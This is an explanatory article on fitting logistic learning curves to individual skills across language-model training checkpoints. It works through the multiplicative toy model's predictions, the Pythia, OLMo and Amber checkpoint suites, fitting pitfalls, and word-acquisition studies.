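# Fitting sigmoidal learning curves to skills across language-model checkpoints

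## The multiplicative model and the curves it predicts

A sigmoidal learning curve is an S-shaped curve that shows how a neural network's performance on one skill changes during training. Performance stays near zero, climbs, and then levels off. Researchers fit a separate curve to each skill of a language model to measure when the skill appears and how long its rise lasts. A simple theory predicts both from how often the skill occurs in the training data. Researchers can test the theory on real language models by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

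A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's outputs and the right answers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Toy problems often use the squared error instead. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift.

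A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a known training step. Most developers release only the final checkpoint, but a few groups have published checkpoint suites, which contain one or more long series of checkpoints, each series from a single training run. Examples include EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Anyone can give every checkpoint in a series the same test and plot the scores against training progress. The resulting learning curve can describe something as broad as grammar or as narrow as a single fact.

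The theory comes from Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They wanted to explain why networks often seem to gain an ability suddenly while their average loss improves smoothly, and they chose a setting simple enough to solve by hand.

### Skills as separate functions

The setting is multitask sparse parity, a puzzle that Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to illustrate their hypothesis that networks learn in discrete units. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. In the first part, the control bits, exactly one bit is 1, and its position determines which subtask applies. The second part is random. Each subtask has its own small set of positions in the second part, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at those positions is even or odd.

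Suppose the third control bit is on and the third subtask uses positions 4, 9 and 20. If those positions hold 1, 0 and 1, the number of ones is even, so the answer is +1. An odd number gives −1. The hard part is finding the positions. Any one or two of them carry no information about the answer, so a network that uses only those does no better than chance.

The share of examples belonging to the k-th subtask is proportional to 1/k^(α + 1), where the experimenter chooses α. With five subtasks and α = 0.6, the first makes up about 59% of the data and the fifth about 4.5%. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 subtasks of this kind, each subtask's loss stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss declined smoothly.

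Nam and colleagues call each subtask a skill and write it as a function g. For skill k, g equals the correct parity, +1 or −1, when control bit k is on, and 0 otherwise. The network's target is the sum of these functions multiplied by a constant S, the target scale. Since only one control bit is on at a time, at most one skill function is nonzero on any input.

The skill strength R measures how much of a skill a network has learned. It is the average, over inputs of type k, of the network's output multiplied by the correct parity. R is near 0 for a network that has learned nothing about the skill and equals S for one that has learned it fully.

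The toy model has the skill functions built in, so it only has to learn how strongly to express each skill, not which positions matter. It stores that strength as the product of two parameters, a and b, where an ordinary linear model would use one. The two parameters stand in for the two layers of a small network, in which a signal passes through one set of weights and then another. For each skill, training has to raise R = ab from a small starting value to S.

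### From a product to a logistic curve

Let a skill have frequency p, and let η be the learning rate. On inputs of that skill, the squared-error loss is ½(S − ab)². Because the skill functions never overlap, the total loss is the sum of these terms, each weighted by its p, and each skill's parameters appear only in its own term. We can therefore solve for each skill separately.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that training becomes continuous. Under it, each parameter changes at a rate of η times the downhill slope of the loss:

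da/dt = η p b (S − ab)

db/dt = η p a (S − ab)

The rate of change of a has b as a factor, and that of b has a as a factor. When both are small, they change slowly, and as either grows, the other changes faster. Time t is measured in training steps.

The product rule gives the growth of R = ab:

dR/dt = η p (a² + b²)(S − R)

The two equations also imply that a² and b² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is simply 2ab, or 2R. Substituting this leaves an equation in R alone:

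dR/dt = 2 η p R (S − R)

Growth is slow at the beginning because R is small, slow at the end because S − R is small, and fastest when R is half of S. To solve it, look at the ratio R/(S − R), the strength gained so far over the strength still missing. Its logarithm rises at a constant rate, which we can call r:

r = 2 η S p

So the ratio itself grows exponentially from its starting value. Solving for R, with R₀ as the initial strength, gives

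R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) exp(−r t))

This is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−r(t − m))), with rate r and midpoint m = ln(S/R₀ − 1)/r.

Frequency and learning rate enter only through r, as a product, so halving either one doubles the time the curve takes to reach any given level. Changing the initial strength shifts the curve in time without changing its steepness. The shift is logarithmic and therefore mild, so starting at 0.01% of the target instead of 1% only doubles the time to the midpoint. The target scale S affects both the rate and the logarithm. If R₀ is small and stays the same, a larger S raises the rate in proportion but the logarithm only slightly, so the midpoint comes sooner.

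Before the equation was applied to skills, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In these networks, each curve tracks the learning of one pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, and the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation. They also simulated a nonlinear network and found curves close to the formula, but warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

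Replacing the product ab with a single parameter removes the initial delay. The solution becomes R/S = 1 − exp(−η p t), which climbs fastest at the first step and slows down from then on. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay to feedback between the two factors, and adds that this feedback breaks down if one factor starts far larger than the other.

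In the single-parameter model, as in the multiplicative one, a skill's time to half strength is proportional to 1/p. Summed over many skills with power-law frequencies, both models give a total loss that falls as training time to the power −α/(α + 1). The two models can be distinguished only by the shape of individual curves, so a smooth power law in the average loss, or rarer skills being learned later, is not evidence for multiplicative learning in particular.

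### A worked example

Suppose a skill starts at 1% of its target strength, so that S/R₀ − 1 = 99. It takes off, reaching 10% of the target, when r t = ln 11, or about 2.4. (This counts the rise from zero, since the initial 1% hardly matters.) It reaches the midpoint at r t = ln 99, or about 4.6, and 90% at about 6.8. The width, which is the time from 10% to 90%, is (ln 81)/r, or about 4.4/r, whatever the starting strength.

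For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a target scale of 1, a skill that occurs in 5% of the examples has an r of 0.001 per step. A skill that occurs in 0.5% of them has an r of 0.0001.

| Event | In units of 1/r | Skill in 5% of examples | Skill in 0.5% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff (10% of target strength) | 2.4 | step 2,400 | step 24,000 |
| Squared-error loss at half its initial value | 3.7 | step 3,700 | step 37,000 |
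| Midpoint (50% of target strength) | 4.6 | step 4,600 | step 46,000 |
| 90% of target strength | 6.8 | step 6,800 | step 68,000 |
| Width | 4.4 | 4,400 steps | 44,000 steps |

The rarer skill takes ten times as long to appear and then ten times as long to finish developing. Its curve rises much more gradually than the other's on a linear time axis, but on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the two curves have the same shape and the rarer skill's is further to the right.

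The second row depends on the loss on the skill, which is ½(S − R)². This loss halves when the remaining error is about 70% of the original, which happens when the strength has reached only 30% of its final value. The loss follows the square of a falling logistic curve, so it is not symmetric about its halfway point. It completes the middle 80% of its fall in 3.5/r, while the strength takes 4.4/r to complete the middle 80% of its rise. Anyone who fitted a logistic curve to the loss and used its midpoint as the midpoint of the skill would place it about a fifth too early. The choice of measure alone produces a mismatch of this size, so the mismatch is not evidence about the network.

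### The test on small networks

A real network has no built-in skill functions, so it must learn which positions matter for each control bit. Nam and colleagues tested the formula on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units (the nodes between input and output). The task had five skills, each depending on three of 32 random bits. They drew 4,000 new examples for each batch and measured the strength of each skill every 50 steps.

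Discovery takes time, so they added one correction to the formula. They first trained a network on a single skill and found that the formula matched its curve if they divided the rate r by 22. They then applied the same factor to the network with five skills. Over repeated runs, the formula predicted close to the right takeoff times for the other skills.

The constant only converts the toy model's time scale into the network's, and the spacing between skills follows from their frequencies, with nothing left to adjust. The test also checks for interference between skills. The constant was measured on a network learning one skill, so its predictions would have failed if the five skills had much disturbed one another's timing. But the fifth skill is only about 13 times rarer than the first, while words in ordinary text differ in frequency by factors of many thousands.

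The formula fit less well at the top of the curves, where the network took longer than predicted to get from mostly learned to fully learned. Nam and colleagues explain that a network needs several hidden units to compute a parity, and that each unit's contribution rises along a roughly sigmoidal curve. The measured strength is the sum of these contributions, so the slowest units delay the final part of the rise. In a tiny network with three hidden units, which they worked through by hand, two of the contributions rose together and the third took about twice as long. Even on a puzzle designed to suit the model, then, the logistic curve approximates the start of learning a skill better than its completion.

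They repeated the timing test on a small transformer with one block and four attention heads. With α = 0.9, the fifth skill is about 21 times rarer than the first. They recorded when each skill reached 5% of its target strength, over five runs, and the times grew in proportion to 1/p, as the formula requires. Their 5% threshold is lower than the 10% used for takeoff here, but any fixed threshold gives the same proportionality in the multiplicative model. Their only evidence for the shape of the transformer's curves is a set of enlarged plots, in which each rise looks sigmoidal.

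The paper speculates that a network without separate skill functions behaves as if it had them because power-law frequencies spread the skills out in time. If the weights useful for a common skill settle before those for a rarer one begin to move, the skills hardly interact. This works for the first few skills. In the worked example's terms, with α = 0.6, the most common skill passes 90% just before the second takes off. But the second is still climbing when the third takes off, and the hundredth and hundred-and-first differ in frequency by under 2%, so they would rise almost together. A weaker starting strength separates the curves more but doesn't remove the overlap. In a system with thousands of skills, something besides their frequencies has to keep them apart.

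*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) later gave theoretical support for part of this. It studies a two-layer network that must recover many separate directions in random data, each with its own weight in the target. Without assuming independence between the directions, it proves that the network learns them almost independently, each in a sharp transition at a time inversely proportional to its weight when other things are equal. Weight here means the size of a term in the target, not how often it occurs, so the parallel with frequency is loose. The transitions are also narrower than logistic ones, since their width shrinks to a vanishing fraction of the time before the transition as the dimension of the data grows.

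*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) increased the number of parity tasks from five to 64. The losses again fell sharply at separate times, and more frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. This correlation is strong, but it should be −1 if the tasks are equally hard and have equal starting strengths. When each task combined two parities, its loss could fall in two steps.

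### Data and model size

Nam and colleagues varied three resources: training time, the number of examples, and the number of hidden units. When they varied the number of examples or hidden units, they trained for a long time and measured the strengths at the end.

The toy model can learn a skill from a single example because its skill functions are built in. A network cannot, so the paper gives each skill in the model a larger set of building blocks, and learning all of them takes a certain number of examples. Setting that number to 800 matched a network trained on one skill, and the same value worked for the network trained on five. On this account, a dataset teaches a skill fully once it holds about 800 examples of it, so a rare skill needs a much larger dataset. Below the threshold, the network did worse than the model and improved more abruptly. The paper suggests that a network treats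 a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise within the common ones, which the model cannot do because it keeps skills strictly separate.

For network size, the corresponding number was four hidden units per skill. The model assigns units to skills in order of frequency, so ten units should cover the first two skills completely and half of the third. In most of the ten runs listed for that size, the network learned the first two almost fully and the third to between 50% and 92%. Two runs did not follow the order of frequency: one learned the fourth skill to 78% and the third not at all, and the other learned the third to 88% but the second to only 4%. Random differences in the initial weights probably explain these exceptions. Networks do favor common skills, but less strictly than the model predicts.

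These experiments used a different optimizer for the size test than for the rest and measured only final strengths. They show which skills a small network ends up with, but not whether it learns them at the same time as a large one.

Nam and colleagues also name two wider limits. Their data follow an idealized power law, and their model can add skills together but cannot represent interactions between them. They left language to future work.

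### Six predictions for checkpoints

The equation gives six predictions about language models that a series of checkpoints could contradict. All six assume that the skills being compared start at the same relative strength.

1. The shape prediction: at a constant learning rate, skill strength follows a logistic curve in training steps. It would fail if strength climbed fastest at the very beginning, rose in two separate steps, or approached its ceiling much more slowly than it left the floor. The two-layer network already shows a mild case of the last. If the learning rate changes during training, the time axis has to be the running total of the learning rate instead of the step count.

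2. The frequency prediction: takeoff time and midpoint are proportional to one over the skill's frequency in the data. Finding that common skills come first is not enough. On a plot of the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the frequency, the points must lie on a line with slope −1, and a clearly different slope refutes the claim. So does a wide spread of times among skills of equal frequency.

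3. The width prediction: width is proportional to midpoint, so that every curve looks alike on a logarithmic time axis. With a start at 1% of the target the ratio is about 0.96, and a weaker start makes it smaller, but it should be the same for all skills in a run. Late skills that rise consistently more sharply on the logarithmic axis than early ones, or more gradually, would count against it.

4. According to the independence prediction, learning one skill does not change when the model learns another. The direct test is to remove a skill from the training data, hold the number of examples of the rest per step fixed, and see whether the other curves move. Existing checkpoints permit a weaker one: look for skills that never take off until some other skill is in place, at times that their own frequencies cannot account for.

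5. The size prediction is that model size decides whether a model learns a skill, not when. The number of parameters appears nowhere in the logistic equation. Two models of different size, with the same data and learning rate, should show the same curve for every skill that both acquire, and the smaller should simply lack some of the rarer ones. A larger model that reliably learns the same skill in fewer steps would refute this.

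6. The monotonicity prediction: a skill that starts to rise does not fall back. In the equation dR/dt is positive whenever R lies between 0 and S, so strength can slow down but never decline. One drop between checkpoints, larger than the measurement noise and present again when the training run is repeated with a different random seed, is enough to contradict it.

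## How a curve is fitted to saved checkpoints

To test these predictions, a researcher needs checkpoints close enough together to measure a skill partway through its rise. In the worked example above, a skill takes 2.8 times as long to reach 90% of its strength as to reach 10%, whatever its frequency. If each checkpoint is saved at twice the step count of the previous one, only one or two fall within that rise. The researcher also needs the training data, ideally in the order the model read it, to count how often each skill came up.

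### The published suites

EleutherAI designed Pythia for studies of this kind. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They trained eight more on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Training each model took 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total, and all the models in a set were trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved each model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints. They also published a tool that reconstructs the contents of every training batch.

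The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains its OLMo models for much longer, with larger gaps between checkpoints. In its *OLMo* repository, Ai2 promises OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. Based on the step and token totals listed there, 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens for the model with 1 billion parameters (1B), 4.2 billion for the 7B model and 8.4 billion for the 13B model. The actual series are less regular. In *Stage clarifications*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user Neelectric listed extra 7B checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900, and several missing later ones. Ai2 replied that it follows no strict 1,000-step rule.

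Ai2 has since released denser early checkpoints for its smallest OLMo 2 model. According to *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 trained the model again from its original starting weights and saved it every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The original release shares only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 with this series, so the new checkpoints are ten times closer together. But the first trained checkpoint still comes after 2.1 billion tokens. The rerun also differs slightly from the original, so a single curve shouldn't mix points from both.

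OLMo 3 comes in two sizes trained with different batch sizes, so the same step number corresponds to a different number of training tokens in each. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) pairs step 1,000 of the 32B model with step 2,000 of the 7B model because both had been trained on about 8.4 billion tokens by then.

LLM360 is a project to publish everything about a training run. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023, *LLM360*) released 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and 143 of CrystalCoder, a model of the same size for English and code. They divided Amber's 1.26 trillion training tokens into 360 equal chunks, so researchers know which chunk the model trained on just before each checkpoint.

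| Model | First checkpoint after step 0 | Tokens between later checkpoints | Tokens in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1 million tokens | 2.1 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 78 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6 billion | about 4.2 billion | 3.9 trillion |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.2 billion | about 4.2 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| OLMo 3 32B | 8.4 billion | 8.4 billion or more | 5.5 trillion |
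| Amber | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.26 trillion |

Much of the learning happens before the first checkpoint in most of these series. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of right and wrong word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In both the smallest and largest Pythia models, the probabilities started to move by about 100 million tokens, or around step 48. OLMo 3 has no public checkpoint near that point. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) faced the same problem with induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a repeated sequence. These form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. The first OLMo model's earliest checkpoint is at 4 billion, so they judged Pythia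 the only public family with early enough checkpoints.

### Fitting four parameters

A skill's learning curve starts as a list of pairs, one per checkpoint: the amount of training x and the score y. The usual fit is a logistic curve between two adjustable levels:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−r (x − m)))

L is the lower level, U the upper level, m the midpoint and r the rate. If the score is surprisal, which falls as the model improves, the curve runs from U down to L.

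The researcher first picks a score. Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden, because an improvement raises it only when the right answer becomes the model's top choice. Probability and surprisal change continuously. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on a copying test rose slightly later than their other three measures.

The next step is to choose rough starting values. The average of the first few scores can serve for L, the average of the last few for U, and the first checkpoint that scores more than halfway from L to U for m. An optimization program then adjusts all four numbers to minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the scores. If some scores are noisier than others, they get less weight in the sum. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

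Suppose the fit to a four-choice test gives L = 25%, U = 85%, m = 20,000 steps and r = 0.00023 per step. Takeoff is the point where accuracy has risen a tenth of the way from L to U, which is 31% here. It comes 2.2/r steps before the midpoint, at about step 10,400. The model reaches 79%, nine tenths of the way, at about step 29,600, so the width is roughly 19,100 steps.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical distance between the curve and the scores, measures how well the curve fits. Many papers instead report R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. R² is a weak test here because any smooth curve that starts low and ends high will account for most of the variation in scores that do the same. Even an R² of 0.98 is therefore little evidence that the rise is logistic. Plotting the differences between the scores and the curve against time, and looking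 for runs of the same sign, is more informative.

The bootstrap gives a range for each parameter. The program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score on them at every checkpoint, and fits the curve again. After many draws, the middle 95% of the fitted midpoints forms an interval for m. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. Measuring the variation from training requires repeated runs with different random seeds. Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each Pythia model, having estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

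### When the checkpoints cannot settle the curve

If L and U are known, fitting the curve reduces to fitting a straight line. If q is the fraction of the rise completed at a checkpoint, then ln(q/(1 − q)) equals r(x − m), a line with slope r that crosses zero at m. Two checkpoints partway up the rise determine the line, and at least three are needed to check that the rise follows it.

When the whole rise falls between two checkpoints, no checkpoint lies partway up it. If the model has completed at most 2% of the rise at step 1,000 and at least 98% at step 2,000, the width is at most about 565 steps, but it could also be 50 or 5, and the midpoint could be almost anywhere in the gap. The optimization program will still return a rate, often a very large one, that depends on where the program stopped. With only one checkpoint on the rise, a steep curve and a shallow one with different midpoints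 can both pass through it.

If training ends early in a skill's rise, the fit can't reliably determine U, the curve's upper limit. Early growth in a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so doubling the curve's height looks almost the same as shifting it earlier. For example, suppose two skills have L = 0 and a rate of 0.00002 per step. One would level off at a probability of 0.5 and has its midpoint at step 230,000, while the other would level off at 1.0 and has its midpoint near step 265,000. Their probabilities differ by about 0.001 at step 100,000 and by about 0.006 at step 143,000, where Pythia's training stops. Modest noise hides differences that small. A researcher can fix U at a value known from elsewhere, or drop the fit and report a threshold time.

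These limits restrict which skills can have the shape of their curves checked. At a constant learning rate, the multiplicative model predicts that a skill rises between about 0.52 and 1.48 times its midpoint. In Pythia, a skill with its midpoint at step 5,000 has five checkpoints during its rise, about enough to show a shape. A skill with its midpoint after step 97,000 doesn't reach 90% before training ends. The usable midpoints therefore span a factor of about 20, and the frequency prediction implies that the skills' frequencies span the same factor. For OLMo 2 7B, the factor is about 125 because the run is longer, though the usable range begins at 21 billion tokens instead of Pythia's 10 billion.

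Using only some of the checkpoints narrows the range further. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so neighbors are a factor of 2.5 apart. This spacing suits a broad picture of development, but only one checkpoint, or occasionally two, would fall on the rise of a multiplicative skill.

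### Steps, log steps and the learning rate

A logistic curve in steps is not a logistic curve in the logarithm of steps. Putting ln t in place of x turns the fitted curve into

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/t)^β)

where β is the steepness on the logarithmic axis. Many papers call this a log-sigmoid.

The multiplicative model predicts the first form, in plain steps, but it also ties the rate r to the midpoint m. If a skill starts at 1% of the target, r × m is always ln 99, or about 4.6. This product is also the curve's steepness at the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, so rare skills should be as steep there as common ones. An ordinary fit leaves r and m free, so a researcher can test the width prediction directly by multiplying the two fitted values for each skill and checking whether the product is constant across skills.

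A logistic in steps and a log-sigmoid with the same midpoint and the same steepness of 4.6 still differ in shape. The logistic reaches 10% of its rise at 0.52 of the midpoint and 90% at 1.48. The log-sigmoid reaches them at 0.62 and 1.61, so it takes off and finishes later. For a midpoint at step 46,000, the logistic takes off at step 24,000 and the log-sigmoid at about 28,500. The curves never differ by more than about 5% of the total rise, which is 3 percentage points on the four-choice test above. That is less than twice the standard error of a single score, so telling the curves apart would take several well-placed checkpoints.

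The logarithmic axis has no place for step 0, so researchers have to drop that checkpoint or shift it slightly. The late checkpoints also crowd together on this axis, since 134 of Pythia's 154 come at step 10,000 or later. For a skill that rises at step 500, nearly all the data describe the plateau, and a slow drift there can pull the fitted upper level and rate away from the values that best fit the rise. Thinning out the late checkpoints reduces this problem.

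A changing learning rate distorts both axes. Under gradient descent, progress follows the running total of the learning rate, and large training runs rarely hold the rate constant. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reports that the rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, a phase called warm-up, and then fell along part of a cosine wave. If the rate rises linearly, its running total grows with the square of the step count, so a curve inside the warm-up looks twice as steep as it should on a logarithmic step axis. Amber's warm-up also lasted 2,000 steps, and the model's first two checkpoints fall within that phase.

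Late in training, the distortion reverses. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. Ignoring warm-up, the first half of the steps contributes 76% of the summed learning rate, and the last quarter contributes under 7%. Three quarters of the way through training, a curve looks only about a third as steep on the logarithmic axis as it would with a constant learning rate. A researcher who plotted raw steps could conclude that rare skills develop unusually slowly, when the schedule alone had stretched their curves.

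Using the running total as x corrects for this, but it requires the actual schedule, which may differ from the textbook formula. For OLMo 3 7B, Ai2 stretched the second half of the cosine to cover more data, and for the 32B model it cut the cosine short. The correction is also approximate. Pythia was trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so progress doesn't follow the learning rate as simply as in the toy model.

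Learning-rate schedules also affect comparisons between model sizes. Pythia's peak learning rate is 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00012 for the largest, about one-eighth as high. In OLMo 3, the 32B model's peak is twice the 7B model's, partly to suit its larger batches. The size prediction assumes equal learning rates, which neither suite has across its full range of sizes.

### Other curves

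Several other curves can describe a rise, and they make different assumptions. A piecewise linear fit joins straight segments at adjustable points called knots, which works well for finding when something starts. Aoyama and colleagues took the first knot as the moment induction heads emerge. The method doesn't need a final plateau, but it doesn't model curvature, so it can't test the shape prediction.

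A double sigmoid adds two logistic curves and suits a score that rises in two steps, as it does for some words. It has seven parameters, while a single logistic curve has four, so it will always fit at least as well, and a fair comparison has to account for the extra three. One way is to fit both curves to every second checkpoint and see which better predicts the scores at the checkpoints in between.

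A generalized additive model builds a curve from many small smooth pieces and penalizes it for bending too much. It assumes no particular shape, so it can reveal a failure of the monotonicity prediction, such as a dip, that a logistic fit would smooth over. For example, Liu and colleagues found that Amber's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell early in training before it began to rise. An additive model's parameters have no direct meaning, though, so takeoff and midpoint have to be read off the finished curve.

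Gompertz and Weibull curves are S-shaped like the logistic but lopsided. The Gompertz curve is steepest when it has completed only 37% of its rise, and it then approaches its ceiling slowly, much as Nam and colleagues' small networks did. The Weibull curve, 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^β), becomes the single-parameter model from the previous section when β equals 1. A fitted β clearly above 1 therefore means that the skill had an initial delay that the single-parameter model cannot produce.

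In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team compared S-curves fitted to the scores of AI agents. The horizontal axis is hours spent on a task, and the model's weights never change. Five agents tried 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields for at least 12 hours each. The team averaged the scores over tasks and fitted five curves in log time or raw time. RMSE is in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

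| Curve | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit (cumulative normal curve in log time) | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The straight line fits clearly worse than the other curves, even allowing for the fact that it has two parameters and they have three. But the fits of the four S-curves are within 0.014 points of each other. So even with very smooth data, a good fit shows that progress was S-shaped but not that the curve was logistic. The comparison also favors rising curves because it uses each agent's best score so far, which cannot fall.

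The team justifies the log-sigmoid by deriving it from a model of a task as a network of parts, in which each solved part helps unlock its neighbors. If x is the fraction solved, then dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x), which is the same growth law as for skill strength but with ln t in place of t. The logarithm comes from assuming that the search needed grows exponentially with difficulty. Nothing comparable is known to hold for gradient descent, so the derivation doesn't support fitting log-sigmoids to checkpoints.

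### What averaging hides

Individual EdgeBench tasks varied far more than the averages did. Scores climbed smoothly on some tasks, but on others they stayed flat for a long time, jumped abruptly or fell. The error of the log-sigmoid fit fell steadily as the EdgeBench team averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

The average score across several skills can follow a smooth curve even if the model learns each skill abruptly. For example, a model might learn ten skills instantly, each jumping from 0 to 1 at a single step. If one has jumped by step 1,000, three by step 2,000, seven by step 4,000, nine by step 8,000 and all ten by step 16,000, the average scores at these steps are 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%. A log-sigmoid with its midpoint near step 2,800 and a steepness of about 2.2 passes within 2.5 percentage points of each average. This curve rises from 10% to 90% over about a 7.4-fold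 increase in training, even though each skill is learned instantly.

The midpoint of the average curve still marks the time by which the model has learned about half the skills. The steepness of the average curve reflects how widely the learning times are spread, not how fast the model learns any one skill. The same applies within a benchmark, where a score of 60% may combine questions the model answers perfectly with others it has not begun to learn. Testing the shape prediction therefore requires curves for single skills or questions, which are also the noisiest.

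### Sigmoids over loss and compute

Researchers also fit sigmoids against quantities other than training progress, for different purposes. Developers often forecast a large model's performance in two stages. They first predict its loss from its size and data, then convert that loss into benchmark accuracy, usually with a sigmoid. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this method with over 500 models to compare ways of selecting training text. The conversion curve plots accuracy against loss, using points from many separate models. If accuracy is an S-shaped function of loss, and loss falls smoothly during a run, accuracy will also follow an S-shaped curve over training steps, even without multiplicative learning.

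*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits a log-sigmoid within single runs, but for reinforcement learning, which takes a model that can already write and rewards it for answers that pass a check. The paper plots the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each, against computing time. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

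To get more stable fits, they chose a sigmoid over a power law and left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run. Leaving out those hours is reasonable for forecasting a ceiling, but on a skill's learning curve it could remove the takeoff, where the multiplicative model worked best on small networks. The fitted sigmoid's steepness also describes an average over 1,000 problems of mixed difficulty.

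## Words and grammar: curves with two steps or a dip

A single word is a natural first candidate for a skill because its frequency is easy to count and its learning curve is easy to compute. The curve is the word's average surprisal at each checkpoint, measured on passages the model has not trained on. Before Pythia or OLMo existed, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained their own models and fitted sigmoids to such curves in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*.

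Chang and Bergen borrowed the method from research on children. Psychologists give parents a standard checklist of words and ask which ones their child says. For each word, they fit a logistic curve to the share of children who say it at each age. The word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children say it. Chang and Bergen took the 611 of the 651 checklist words that their models treat as one token, and looked for an equivalent age in four small models of 37 to 109 million parameters. Two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. Within each pair, one model predicted a word from the words before it and the other from the words on both sides.

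Each model trained for a million steps on books and Wikipedia articles. Chang and Bergen tested it at 208 checkpoints, using up to 512 passages per word. The checkpoints were 100 steps apart at the start of training and 10,000 apart at the end. They measured surprisal in bits. An untrained model gives each of the 30,004 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so chance surprisal is 14.9 bits.

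They defined a word's age of acquisition as the training step at which its fitted sigmoid crosses a cutoff halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached on that word. They chose this over the sigmoid's midpoint, which is simpler but sometimes took absurd values. For the word "for" in one LSTM, the measurements covered only the tail of the fitted curve, and the fit put the upper level at 156,753 bits and the midpoint at less than a billionth of the first training step. Even then, the curve can still follow the data over the measured range, so the step where it crosses a fixed cutoff remains usable.

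### A tight relation with frequency, and its slope

All four models learned frequent words first. A word's log frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variance in age of acquisition. Adding word length, concreteness, part of speech and the length of the sentences the word appears in raised this only to 92–95%. The earliest words, such as "the", "of" and "she", were all among the most frequent 3% of the list, and the latest, such as "giraffe" and "popsicle", were all in the least frequent 15%. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) later found the same order in sigmoids fitted to individual tokens.

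The frequency prediction also requires the points to lie along a line with slope −1 on logarithmic axes. Chang and Bergen ran the right regression to test this, using the logarithms of step and frequency, but they report its sign and R² without the slope. An R² of 0.94 measures only how close the points are to a line, and lines with slopes of −1, −0.5 and −0.2 could all produce it.

Chang and Bergen's learning-rate schedule also changes the expected slope. The rate climbed steadily over the first 10,000 steps, so its running total grew with the square of the step count. If a word needs a running total proportional to 1/p, it is learned at a step proportional to 1/√p, and the expected slope during warm-up is −0.5. A slope of −1 should appear only among words learned after warm-up. Many of the words were probably learned during warm-up. When Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language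 Model From Scratch*, trained GPT-2 with similar settings on one of the same collections of books, the checklist words reached the halfway mark at around step 1,000 on average. Chang and Bergen took base-10 logarithms of steps and natural logarithms of frequencies, so in their units a slope of −1 becomes −0.43 and a slope of −0.5 becomes −0.22. Their study supports the order of learning, but the proportionality remains open until someone compares the fitted slope with these values.

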